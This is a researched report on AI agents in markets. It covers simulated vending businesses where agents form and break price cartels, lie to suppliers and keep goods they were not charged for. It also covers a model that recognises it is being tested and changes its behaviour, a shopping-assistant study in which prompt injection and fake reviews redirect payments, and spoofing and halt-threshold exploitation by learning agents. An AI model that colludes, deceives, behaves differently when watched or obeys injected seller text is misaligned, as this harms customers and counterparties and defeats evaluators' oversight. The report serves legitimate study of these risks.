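Agents can break explicit price agreements, as one did in a game from July. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

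Each machine can increase its profit by undercutting the others. If the three machines sell a total of 90 bottles a day and split the customers evenly at $2.15, each makes a daily profit of $19.50. If one machine charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it makes $57.60.

Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same article. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, and then matched the $2.14 price. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty. Management answered every message with the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. By then, customers were paying one cent less than the cartel price, so they had gained almost nothing from the betrayal.

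In the most recent Arena results, however, none of the models colluded. These came from four games in September between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's AI company. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, while Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

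Other misconduct continued, with all three models lying to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, took about 21% off the prices it had paid and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower figures. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, which excludes honest memory errors.

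Cheating doesn't seem necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, earned the most of any model in the September comparison of single-player results, with an average of $15,515. Opus 5.5 made $9,235 and Opus 5 made $11,182. It is also unclear whether the cartels increased profits. Based on the balances TechFeed reports, the three July competitors finished with about $17,600 between them, while the three in September averaged more than $26,500 without colluding, though the September models may have been better at running the business.

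It is hard to tell whether the newer models would refuse to join a cartel in a real market. Claude Fable 5.2, which Andon Labs tested in November, recognised the simulation and remembered details from a paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth in the single-player version. A model that suspects a test may hold back, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail experiment, or it may treat the test as a game in which a cartel harms nobody.

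Andon Labs has since let agents start real businesses. In December, those listed on the page for its *Make Me a Million-Bench* had made few sales and lost small amounts, so they had no market power to abuse. One that sells funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

### Assistants that take the first offer

The buyers in *Agent Bazaar*'s shop market always choose the lowest price they see, but buyers that run on language models are less careful. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI assistants shop for customers and other agents represent restaurants or building contractors. In the larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 businesses. Each assistant searches, sends messages, receives offers and pays.

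A customer might want a particular dish in a restaurant with live music. The customer's gain is

V × F − price

where V is twice the usual price of the order and F is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. For an order that usually costs $11, a suitable restaurant that charges $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. An unsuitable one at the same price leaves the customer $10 worse off.

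The better models came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches directly. When the assistants had to search for themselves, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced that gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

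The assistants also strongly favoured whichever business replied first, accepting the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was about 4.5 times (60% against 13%) in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, so the falling gains in the search experiment are better evidence that customers lose out.

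A business that sells to such assistants would earn more by replying faster than by improving its product, and its competitors would have to speed up as well. Stock exchanges have a similar speed race, and the same remedy might work here: holding back offers for a few seconds and showing them all at once. When three identical businesses appeared together in search results, the leading models chose almost evenly among them, so this would probably remove much of the advantage of replying first, although the study didn't test it.

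Sellers can also exploit assistants through what they write. The researchers edited one business's description to include fake awards, invented customer reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, which hides text that looks like an instruction to the assistant, such as an order to choose this restaurant regardless of the alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the strongest injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also misled the small open models.

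These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on both counts. The businesses also didn't learn, whereas a seller that could see which descriptions brought in orders would keep rewriting them until one worked.

### Why some agents undercut each other and others collude

*Agent Bazaar* and Vending-Bench Arena differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The number of sellers, five in one and three or four in the other, probably explains little by itself. In a cartel of n sellers who split the customers evenly, a seller that undercuts slightly gets about n times its usual profit for one day. If the others then compete the profit away for good, not undercutting is worthwhile when the daily discount factor γ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.80 for five. An agent that cares about its balance after a year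 of daily sales should easily exceed both thresholds.

What the sellers can see and say to each other probably matters more. The Arena models could propose a price by email, learn who had accepted and complain to whoever broke the agreement. The shops in *Agent Bazaar* saw a sample of the previous day's prices and three days of their own results, but couldn't propose anything. A shop that wanted to stop a price war could only raise its price and hope the others noticed before it ran out of customers. Still, Sonnet's five shops kept their prices well above cost without messages, as did the pricing agents that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested and the reinforcement-learning traders in Dou and colleagues' quiet markets.

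What buyers can see also affects how agents behave. When Karten and colleagues varied this and held the rest of the market fixed, price wars became more destructive as each buyer compared more shops. The evidence that the choice of model matters is similarly direct. Gemini and Sonnet behaved in opposite ways in the same shops, and Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game while its successor refused to join any, although the two faced different opponents.

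Neither study varied the number of sellers or their ability to communicate. Letting the shops in *Agent Bazaar* email each other would be a simple test of whether the models that ruined one another would form a cartel instead. Replacing the programmed buyers with language models would be just as informative, because a shop gains little by undercutting its rivals if these buyers accept the first offer they receive.

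## Trading halts, price limits and kill switches

A price war between shops takes weeks, which leaves time to step in, but a crash on an exchange can be over before anyone has found the cause. Exchanges therefore rely partly on controls that work even when nobody knows the cause. A circuit breaker automatically pauses or limits trading, either across the whole market or in a single share, once prices move past a set threshold. A kill switch stops one trader, firm or program from trading.

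### Halting the whole market

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. The presidential task force that investigated the crash argued that planned halts would be better than the unplanned breakdowns that had interrupted trading that month. The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms.

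| Year | Falls that trigger a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of the day (different in the afternoon) |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

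The 1997 thresholds were too low because they were fixed numbers of points, which shrank in percentage terms as the Dow rose. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall halted trading at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow dropped another 200 points, and the market closed for the day at 3:30. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without reaching the first of the thresholds set in 1998, which showed that they were too high.

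Under the 2012 rules, the exchanges measure falls from the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 closed at 6,000, trading the next day would halt at 5,580, again at 5,220, and for the rest of the day at 4,800. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A halt stops trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and in the options on them.

### Price bands for single shares

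A single share can crash while the index barely moves. Under the LULD Plan (short for "limit up-limit down"), American exchanges can't trade a share outside a band around its recent price:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It updates only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%. The price bands are set 5% from the reference price for most large companies, doubling in the last 25 minutes of the day, and 10% from it for most smaller ones. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands.

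If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, a band of five per cent allows trades only between $23.75 and $26.25. Heavy selling might bring the lowest offer down to $23.75 while the highest bid is $23.60, which is outside the band. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 or the sellers cancel within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading in the share on all exchanges for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five.

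Because the band follows the price, it stops sudden falls but not slow ones. A share that loses 1% a minute would lose 45% of its value in an hour without reaching the edge of the band, because it would never be more than about 3.5% below its reference price. This is partly reasonable, since a slow fall gives buyers time to react.

Economists at the SEC have found some evidence that the bands help. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, quickly reversed price moves were rarer under the bands than when single shares had no limits. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found that prices tend to return inside the old band after a pause. This suggests that many pauses come from a brief shortage of orders rather than from news, and a pause should help most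 when orders are briefly short. But exchanges did not cancel fewer trades under the bands than under the simpler single-share breakers that the bands replaced. These studies compare different periods, so market changes may account for some of the differences.

### Controls inside the firm

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that appear to be mistakes, such as duplicates or unreasonably large or small orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule.

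European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require similar limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages. A firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange. A program that has repeated the same strategy a set number of times must shut down until a staff member restarts it.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lacked effective controls in August 2012, a year after the market access rule began to apply. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges, still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once an order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and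 did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

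When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for customers whose trades were already complete. While searching for the fault, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the other seven servers, and this started Power Peg on those servers too.

In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions worth another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, and the SEC later fined it $12 million.

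Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that held the growing positions, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit could have stopped the router almost at once. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that didn't display the limits and gave no automatic alerts. A market-wide circuit breaker would have helped little, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so the effects on an index largely cancelled out.

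Knight's case was a malfunction rather than an exploit, since Knight lost about $460 million. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight did over half the trading. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones. As a group they probably gained, because much of Knight's loss must have been their profit.

Limits on losses and positions work well against this kind of accident. They are much less effective against an exploitative strategy, because it makes money. A loss limit would have stopped Byrd's simulated spoofing agent only on the occasional days when it lost heavily.

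### Giving buyers time to return

The main argument for halting a crash is that buyers need time to arrive. In the earlier feedback example, an initial fall of 1% grows to 10% when each fall causes another that is 0.9 times as large (g = 0.9). Suppose trading halts after 12 falls, with the price down 7.2%. If buyers use the pause to place orders and g drops to 0.5, the remaining falls add 0.3 percentage points, for a total of 7.5%. If the halt frightens buyers away instead and g rises to 0.95, the total is 13.1%.

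A pause also gives firms time to find errors. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange report (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), notes that automated market makers often shut themselves down when prices look impossible, because a faulty data feed is usually the more likely explanation. Staff then have to confirm that the prices are real before the program buys again. A few minutes might also be enough for a company to deny a fake headline like the one that made Wang and Saxena's language-model agents sell everything, but the denial would help only if the agents read it.

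The best test of market-wide halts came in March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 set off four of them in eight trading days.

| Date | Start of halt | S&P 500's lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the 13% threshold. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. The MWCB Working Group found that volatility then settled to about the same level as on other turbulent days that spring, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This is weak evidence that the halts calmed the market, because share prices are usually most volatile just after the opening and might have settled anyway, and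 because the exchanges were evaluating their own rule.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is more informative because it uses a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased in the first few minutes after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, so the halts seem to have brought buyers back. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, likewise found that selling pressure eased after the halts.

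### The magnet effect

A publicly known threshold for halting trading can also speed up a fall. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who fear a halt will trade earlier, which makes the halt more likely. This is known as the magnet effect.

Suppose an investor has to sell some shares by the end of the day to make a payment. Selling them all at once would cost 10 cents a share more than spreading the sale over the afternoon. If a halt comes first, the delay costs the investor k per share, for instance in interest on an emergency loan. With a probability q of a halt, it is better to sell at once when

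q × k > 10 cents

If the halt would last for the rest of the day, k might be $1, and the investor sells as soon as the chance of a halt passes 10%. If it would last only 15 minutes, k might be 12 cents, because the investor can still sell afterwards, and the investor waits until a halt is 83% likely. Every early sale lowers the price and so raises q for everyone else.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the same feedback in a mathematical model of a whole market. As the price approaches the threshold, volatility rises drastically and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model's predictions. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices.

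The best-known real example is from China, where the regulator withdrew a new circuit breaker after four trading days in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market closed early on the first day, Monday 4 January, and again on Thursday. The German broadcaster DW reported that on Thursday the index took only one minute after the first halt to reach the 7% limit. The regulator suspended the system that evening. In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it said that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but had a "magnet effect" that accelerated it.

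China's thresholds were badly suited to its market. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, noted that they would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. The S&P 500 fell 7% or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The two Chinese thresholds were also just two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. The American breaker of October 1997 had the same faults, and the MWCB Working Group reports a view that they may have added to the selling after the first halt.

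But these episodes don't prove a magnet effect. Chinese shares were already under pressure for other reasons, as Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* pointed out. Sell orders also build up during a halt, and they could have pushed the index down another two percentage points in a minute even if nobody had feared a second halt.

Evidence from March 2020 points against a magnet effect. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March and recovered without reaching the 7% threshold, and on 16 March it turned back before reaching the 13% threshold. The WFE also found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures prices had plunged overnight, so share traders had little time to sell before a halt. The index also never came near the 20% threshold, the only American one that closes the market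 for the day. The investor's arithmetic suggests that a magnet effect would be strongest there, and the working group drew no conclusion about that threshold because it had no data. A 15-minute halt probably causes little early selling, but there is more reason to worry that a closure until the next day would cause it.

### 24 August 2015: 1,278 pauses

Price bands on single shares can also make it harder for buyers to act. On 24 August 2015, after share prices had fallen around the world overnight, American exchanges received a large number of sell orders at the opening. The bands caused 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. The SEC counted 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are usually funds that own a basket of shares and trade like a share, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Four-fifths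 of exchange-traded products had no pauses, but 79 had at least five each.

A market maker normally works out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it owns. On the morning of August 24, 2015, many of these shares had not started trading or were paused, so market makers had less information and posted fewer orders. The funds' prices then dropped, which triggered pauses in the funds too. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff study by Gerig and Murphy, attributes the funds' pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that stop-loss orders meant to limit clients' losses to 15% had led to losses of 30%.

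Many market makers told the New York Stock Exchange they had wanted to buy more. Some feared that a market-wide halt would leave them with shares they couldn't sell. Others had reached the automatic risk limits that the market access rule requires, and staff had to override these before the trading program could continue. These firms had an interest in blaming the rules, but their explanation is plausible. Controls that protect each firm from its own mistakes can remove many buyers from a market at once.

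The bands also slowed the recovery. At the time, they were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, or 10% for a large company. A share could therefore drop from $100 to $90 with at most one pause. After 9:45 the bands narrowed to 5%, so a quick recovery would hit the upper limit at $94.50 and, if trading resumed at that price, again at $99.23. According to Wilson and colleagues, more than 60% of the day's pauses came from prices hitting the upper limit.

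The exchanges have since removed the wider bands at the opening and changed the first reference price for shares that don't trade in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the reference price change, which suggests that many earlier pauses had served no purpose.

### What a learning agent could do with a threshold

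A learning agent treats a halt as one more feature of the environment that affects its profit. Suppose an agent observes how far the market is from a closure and faces the same costs as the investor above, losing 10 cents a share by selling in a hurry and $1 by getting caught in the closure. In training, the market closes in 4% of cases after coming within three percentage points of the threshold, 8% after coming within two and 25% after coming within one. The agent comes to estimate that waiting costs 4, 8 and 25 cents a share at these distances, while selling at once costs 10 cents, so it learns to sell when the market comes within one point of the threshold.

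If many agents learn this rule, their sales make the market more likely to fall the last point. This also raises the chance of a closure from two points away. Once that chance passes 10%, the agents learn to start selling two points away. This would be a magnet effect, and it would arise without anyone telling the agents what a halt is for.

An agent might also learn to stay within the limits, for example by pushing up a share's price by 1% a minute without reaching the price band. Or it might learn to cause a pause, if it held something that became more valuable when others couldn't trade. On 24 August 2015, some funds fell 40% while the shares they owned had not started trading. One adviser tried to buy such funds but couldn't type the orders fast enough. A program that was fast enough would have helped the sellers by raising the price, but it would have exploited the sellers if it had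 first driven the shares into a pause to make the funds cheap.

These possibilities are inferences. The evidence on thresholds comes from mathematical models and real markets, while the evidence that learning agents exploit predictable reactions comes from simulations such as Byrd's and Mizuta's. Combining the two is reasonable because a published threshold is among the most predictable things in a market. Keeping the threshold secret would probably not help for long, since an agent could estimate it from past halts. Secrecy would also give ordinary investors less idea of when they might be unable to sell.

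### What a halt requires

A halt works only if someone can stop trading everywhere it could continue. Even American exchanges, with decades of practice, do this imperfectly. In March 2020, the Chicago futures exchange learned of each stock-market halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause steadied the futures market while many shares kept falling. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common halt. If Hyperliquid had stopped trading on 10 October 2025, prices on Binance could have kept falling, and Hyperliquid's traders would have been unable to respond.

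A halt also depends on a reliable measure of the problem. The market-wide breaker didn't trip on 24 August 2015 because the official S&P 500 fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. According to the SEC summary reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index still used the previous trading day's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. The largest fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%. Even an accurate index can miss the problem, as in August 2007, when quantitative funds lost heavily on a day the S&P 500 rose.

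Choosing a measure would be harder still in a market where AI agents run the shops. A rule that froze prices after a steep fall might have interrupted the price war in *Agent Bazaar*, but it could also have protected the vending-machine cartel when one member undercut the others. Anyone who proposes circuit breakers for such markets has to decide which price falls are harmful.

Finally, trading has to restart without setting off another halt. Exchanges usually do this with a single auction of the orders that arrived during the pause. In August 2015, exchanges used different methods to set the reopening price and handle these orders, and ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained that this added to the confusion. Since October 2020, the main share-index futures have reopened five minutes before shares do after a market-wide halt, so that share traders have a recent price to guide them.

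Even a well-designed halt does not stop most exploitative strategies, because they don't move prices far enough to trigger it. In the earlier examples, the spoofer moved the price by 1%, the racing firms competed for about 0.1%, and the colluding traders in Dou and colleagues' quiet markets kept price movements moderate. None of these would come near a 5% band. The planning agents' bubble might if it happened within minutes, but the agents could buy more slowly.

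When a halt interrupts a cascade, the same programs can return a few minutes later with the same strategies, which are as profitable as before. To find a spoofer, an exchange or regulator has to examine orders as well as prices.

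## Market surveillance and the difficulty of proving intent

False orders do not appear in a list of completed trades, because the spoofer cancels them before they are filled. Surveillance teams at brokers, exchanges and regulators therefore work from records of every order, including changes and cancellations. Software searches these records for suspicious patterns, and investigators decide which ones to pursue. In a spoofing case they usually also have to prove what the trader intended, which is hard even when the trader is a person.

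### From an order to an investigation

Suppose an account offers to sell 500 shares at $10.02 and then bids for 20,000 shares just below the market price. A buyer takes the 500 shares, and a fifth of a second later the account cancels its bids. A simple detector flags any account that posts a large order on one side of the order book, trades on the other side and then quickly cancels the large order.

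An analyst looks for an innocent explanation. News may have arrived at that moment, or the account may belong to a market maker that updates all its prices after every sale. If the pattern keeps recurring, investigators can ask the firm for the trader's messages and the program's code, but only if they know who placed the orders.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

For decades, American regulators got this information by sending questionnaires to brokers, first on paper and later electronically. Separate databases covered shares and options. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), combining these sources was slow and prone to error. On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, the SEC proposed a single record. That record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), tracks each order for American shares and options through every change,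 cancellation and trade on all exchanges. The exchanges did not report it fully working until July 2024.

The CAT is much larger and more expensive than planned. The 2016 plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost $55.8 million a year to run. The original 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million.

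The SEC has also removed customers' names, addresses and birth years for privacy reasons. Regulators who want to know who is behind an account still have to ask brokers through the electronic questionnaires.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which 29 exchanges and associations now run jointly, and funding it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same data as before, directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

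The proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the usual winning margin in London's speed races. An exchange records the order in which it receives messages, but the firms' own timestamps would often not show which firm acted first.

The CAT doesn't cover futures, which the CFTC oversees. If an agent posted false orders in the futures market to move the price of a share fund, only its trades in the fund would appear in the CAT.

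### Labels for algorithms in Europe

European regulators can also find out which program generated an order. *Regulated Markets*, the part of the EU's MiFID II directive that deals with exchanges, requires trading firms to flag algorithmic orders and identify both the algorithm and the person responsible.

A software vendor's guide, kodihq's *MiFID II / MiFIR Flagging Requirements*, describes a format in which one field identifies the person or algorithm that decided to invest, and another identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the order. Code 22 marks an algorithm, and code 24 marks a person. If a fund manager decides to buy 100,000 shares and a program splits the purchase into small orders, the first field identifies the manager and the second identifies the program.

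An order counts as algorithmic if a program chose its price, size or timing, even if a trader then approved it. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, makes this explicit. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules on algorithmic trading by having an employee approve everything an AI agent suggests.

These labels work best for programs that stay the same. A learning agent may keep its label while its strategy changes completely. Firms also assign their own labels, so the labels don't show when two firms are using the same AI model. Proposed identity systems for AI agents could show this.

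### Why most alerts are false

Manipulation is rare compared with ordinary trading, so even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million order sequences are manipulative. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 99 manipulative sequences and about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Manipulative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
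| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, just under 1%, are real. If an analyst needs half an hour for each, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, so roughly half of all alerts would be real. But a detector that strict would probably miss more manipulation.

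Investigators can do better by looking for accounts with unusually many alerts. Suppose the million sequences come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 sequences each. An honest account triggers about ten false alerts. If one account is behind all 100 manipulative sequences, it triggers about 108 and is easy to spot.

Now suppose that 100 customers use the same AI agent, and it manipulates the market once in each account. Each account triggers about 11 alerts instead of 10, which nobody would notice. Together, the accounts trigger 1,098 alerts instead of the expected 1,000 or so, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Investigators can detect this gap only if they know the accounts share an agent.

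### Spoofing and intent

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, prohibits traders in futures markets from bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. According to 2013 guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), recklessness isn't enough to violate this ban. In share markets, authorities use older and broader laws against fraud and manipulation, which also depend on the trader's state of mind.

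The ban on spoofing depends on intent because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. A market maker may cancel thousands of bids a day as prices move, but is willing to buy if someone accepts a bid before it is cancelled, whereas a spoofer hopes that nobody will accept.

Prosecutors can sometimes infer intent from the design of a program. In 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the spoofing ban. His program placed a small order on one side of the order book and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second. It also cancelled them as soon as anyone filled part of one, which makes little sense for a trader who wants the orders filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia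 had wanted the large orders to work as decoys.

### Sarao and JPMorgan

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures using customised software that placed large sell orders a little above the market price. The software kept moving the orders as the price changed, so they were unlikely to be filled. On the day of the 2010 flash crash, these orders were worth about $200 million, and the software changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

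American authorities charged Navinder Sarao on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the 2010 flash crash. The exchange had questioned him about cancelled orders as early as 2009, so the delay wasn't simply a failure to notice him. Sarao said that he traded on intuition, and it is hard to disprove a trader's claim that he often changes his mind from order records alone. His emails were stronger evidence of intent. In one, he complained to a software developer that other traders kept filling his spoof orders, which was costing him money.

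Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea did not settle how much he had contributed to the crash. The CFTC held him significantly responsible for the imbalance between buy and sell orders, but he had switched off the program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. At his trial in 2019, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Sarao's intent was therefore much easier to establish than Thakkar's.

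JPMorgan's traders placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in futures on precious metals and US government bonds between 2008 and 2016. In September 2020, the bank agreed to pay $920.2 million, the largest sum the CFTC had ever imposed. The sum consisted of $436.4 million in penalties, $311.7 million in compensation for other traders' losses and $172 million in forfeited profits. On these figures, P was $172 million and E was about −$312 million, so others lost almost twice as much as the bank gained.

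The CFTC also found that JPMorgan had failed to supervise its traders. The bank's own surveillance had produced alerts, the exchange and the CFTC had made inquiries, and one of its traders had reported misconduct. Better detectors would have helped little, because the bank did not act on the alerts it already had.

### When nobody asked for the pattern

Suppose a firm trains an agent to make a profit, and the agent learns to post large orders and cancel them, as the agent in Byrd's simulation did. Nobody at the firm wanted this, and no emails mention spoofing. The agent's value estimates favour cancelling, which is arguably a kind of plan, and a language-model agent might write such a plan down in its reasoning. But American spoofing law was written for people and companies, and none of the people involved intended to cancel the orders.

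A court could still infer intent from what the developers did and knew. If tests showed that the agent's small orders were often filled and its large ones almost never were, and the firm used it anyway, the firm would have trouble claiming that the pattern was an accident. This approach keeps the distinction between wrongdoing and bad luck, which matters most when the punishment may be prison.

This approach works less well against a firm that never examines its agent's strategy, because such a firm has less to hide. Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer, proposes a partial solution in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Courts would apply the usual tests of intent when people closely supervise a program they understand, and relax them when a firm lets an opaque program act on its own. Firms could then no longer benefit from knowing less. But a relaxed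 test of intent is close to a test of carelessness, and it would be hard to justify convicting someone of a crime for carelessness under a law that requires an intention to cancel orders.

### Judging by effects

Regulators could look at an agent's effect on the market instead of its intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already partly does this, because it covers orders likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand even if nobody can prove intent, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice.

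Goldstein argues for a similar change in the rules on collusion. Regulators have looked for communication or intent on the assumption that people have trouble colluding without them. Learning agents can collude without either, so rules that require such evidence would miss their collusion. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow reached a related conclusion about human sellers in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), arguing that the law should focus more on whether sellers succeed in coordinating on high prices and less on how they communicate.

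The main objection to an effects-based rule is that it may punish ordinary competition. In *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962), the legal scholar Donald Turner pointed out that a firm with few competitors can't sensibly ignore how they will react to its prices, and that a court can't order it to. The same difficulty arises with the two traders and the underpriced share. When the share was worth $12.40, they colluded by buying 600 shares each, which took the price to $11.20. But two honest competitors who believed the share was worth only $11.80 would also have bought 600 each and taken the price to $11.20. A regulator who saw only the orders and the price could not tell the two cases apart.

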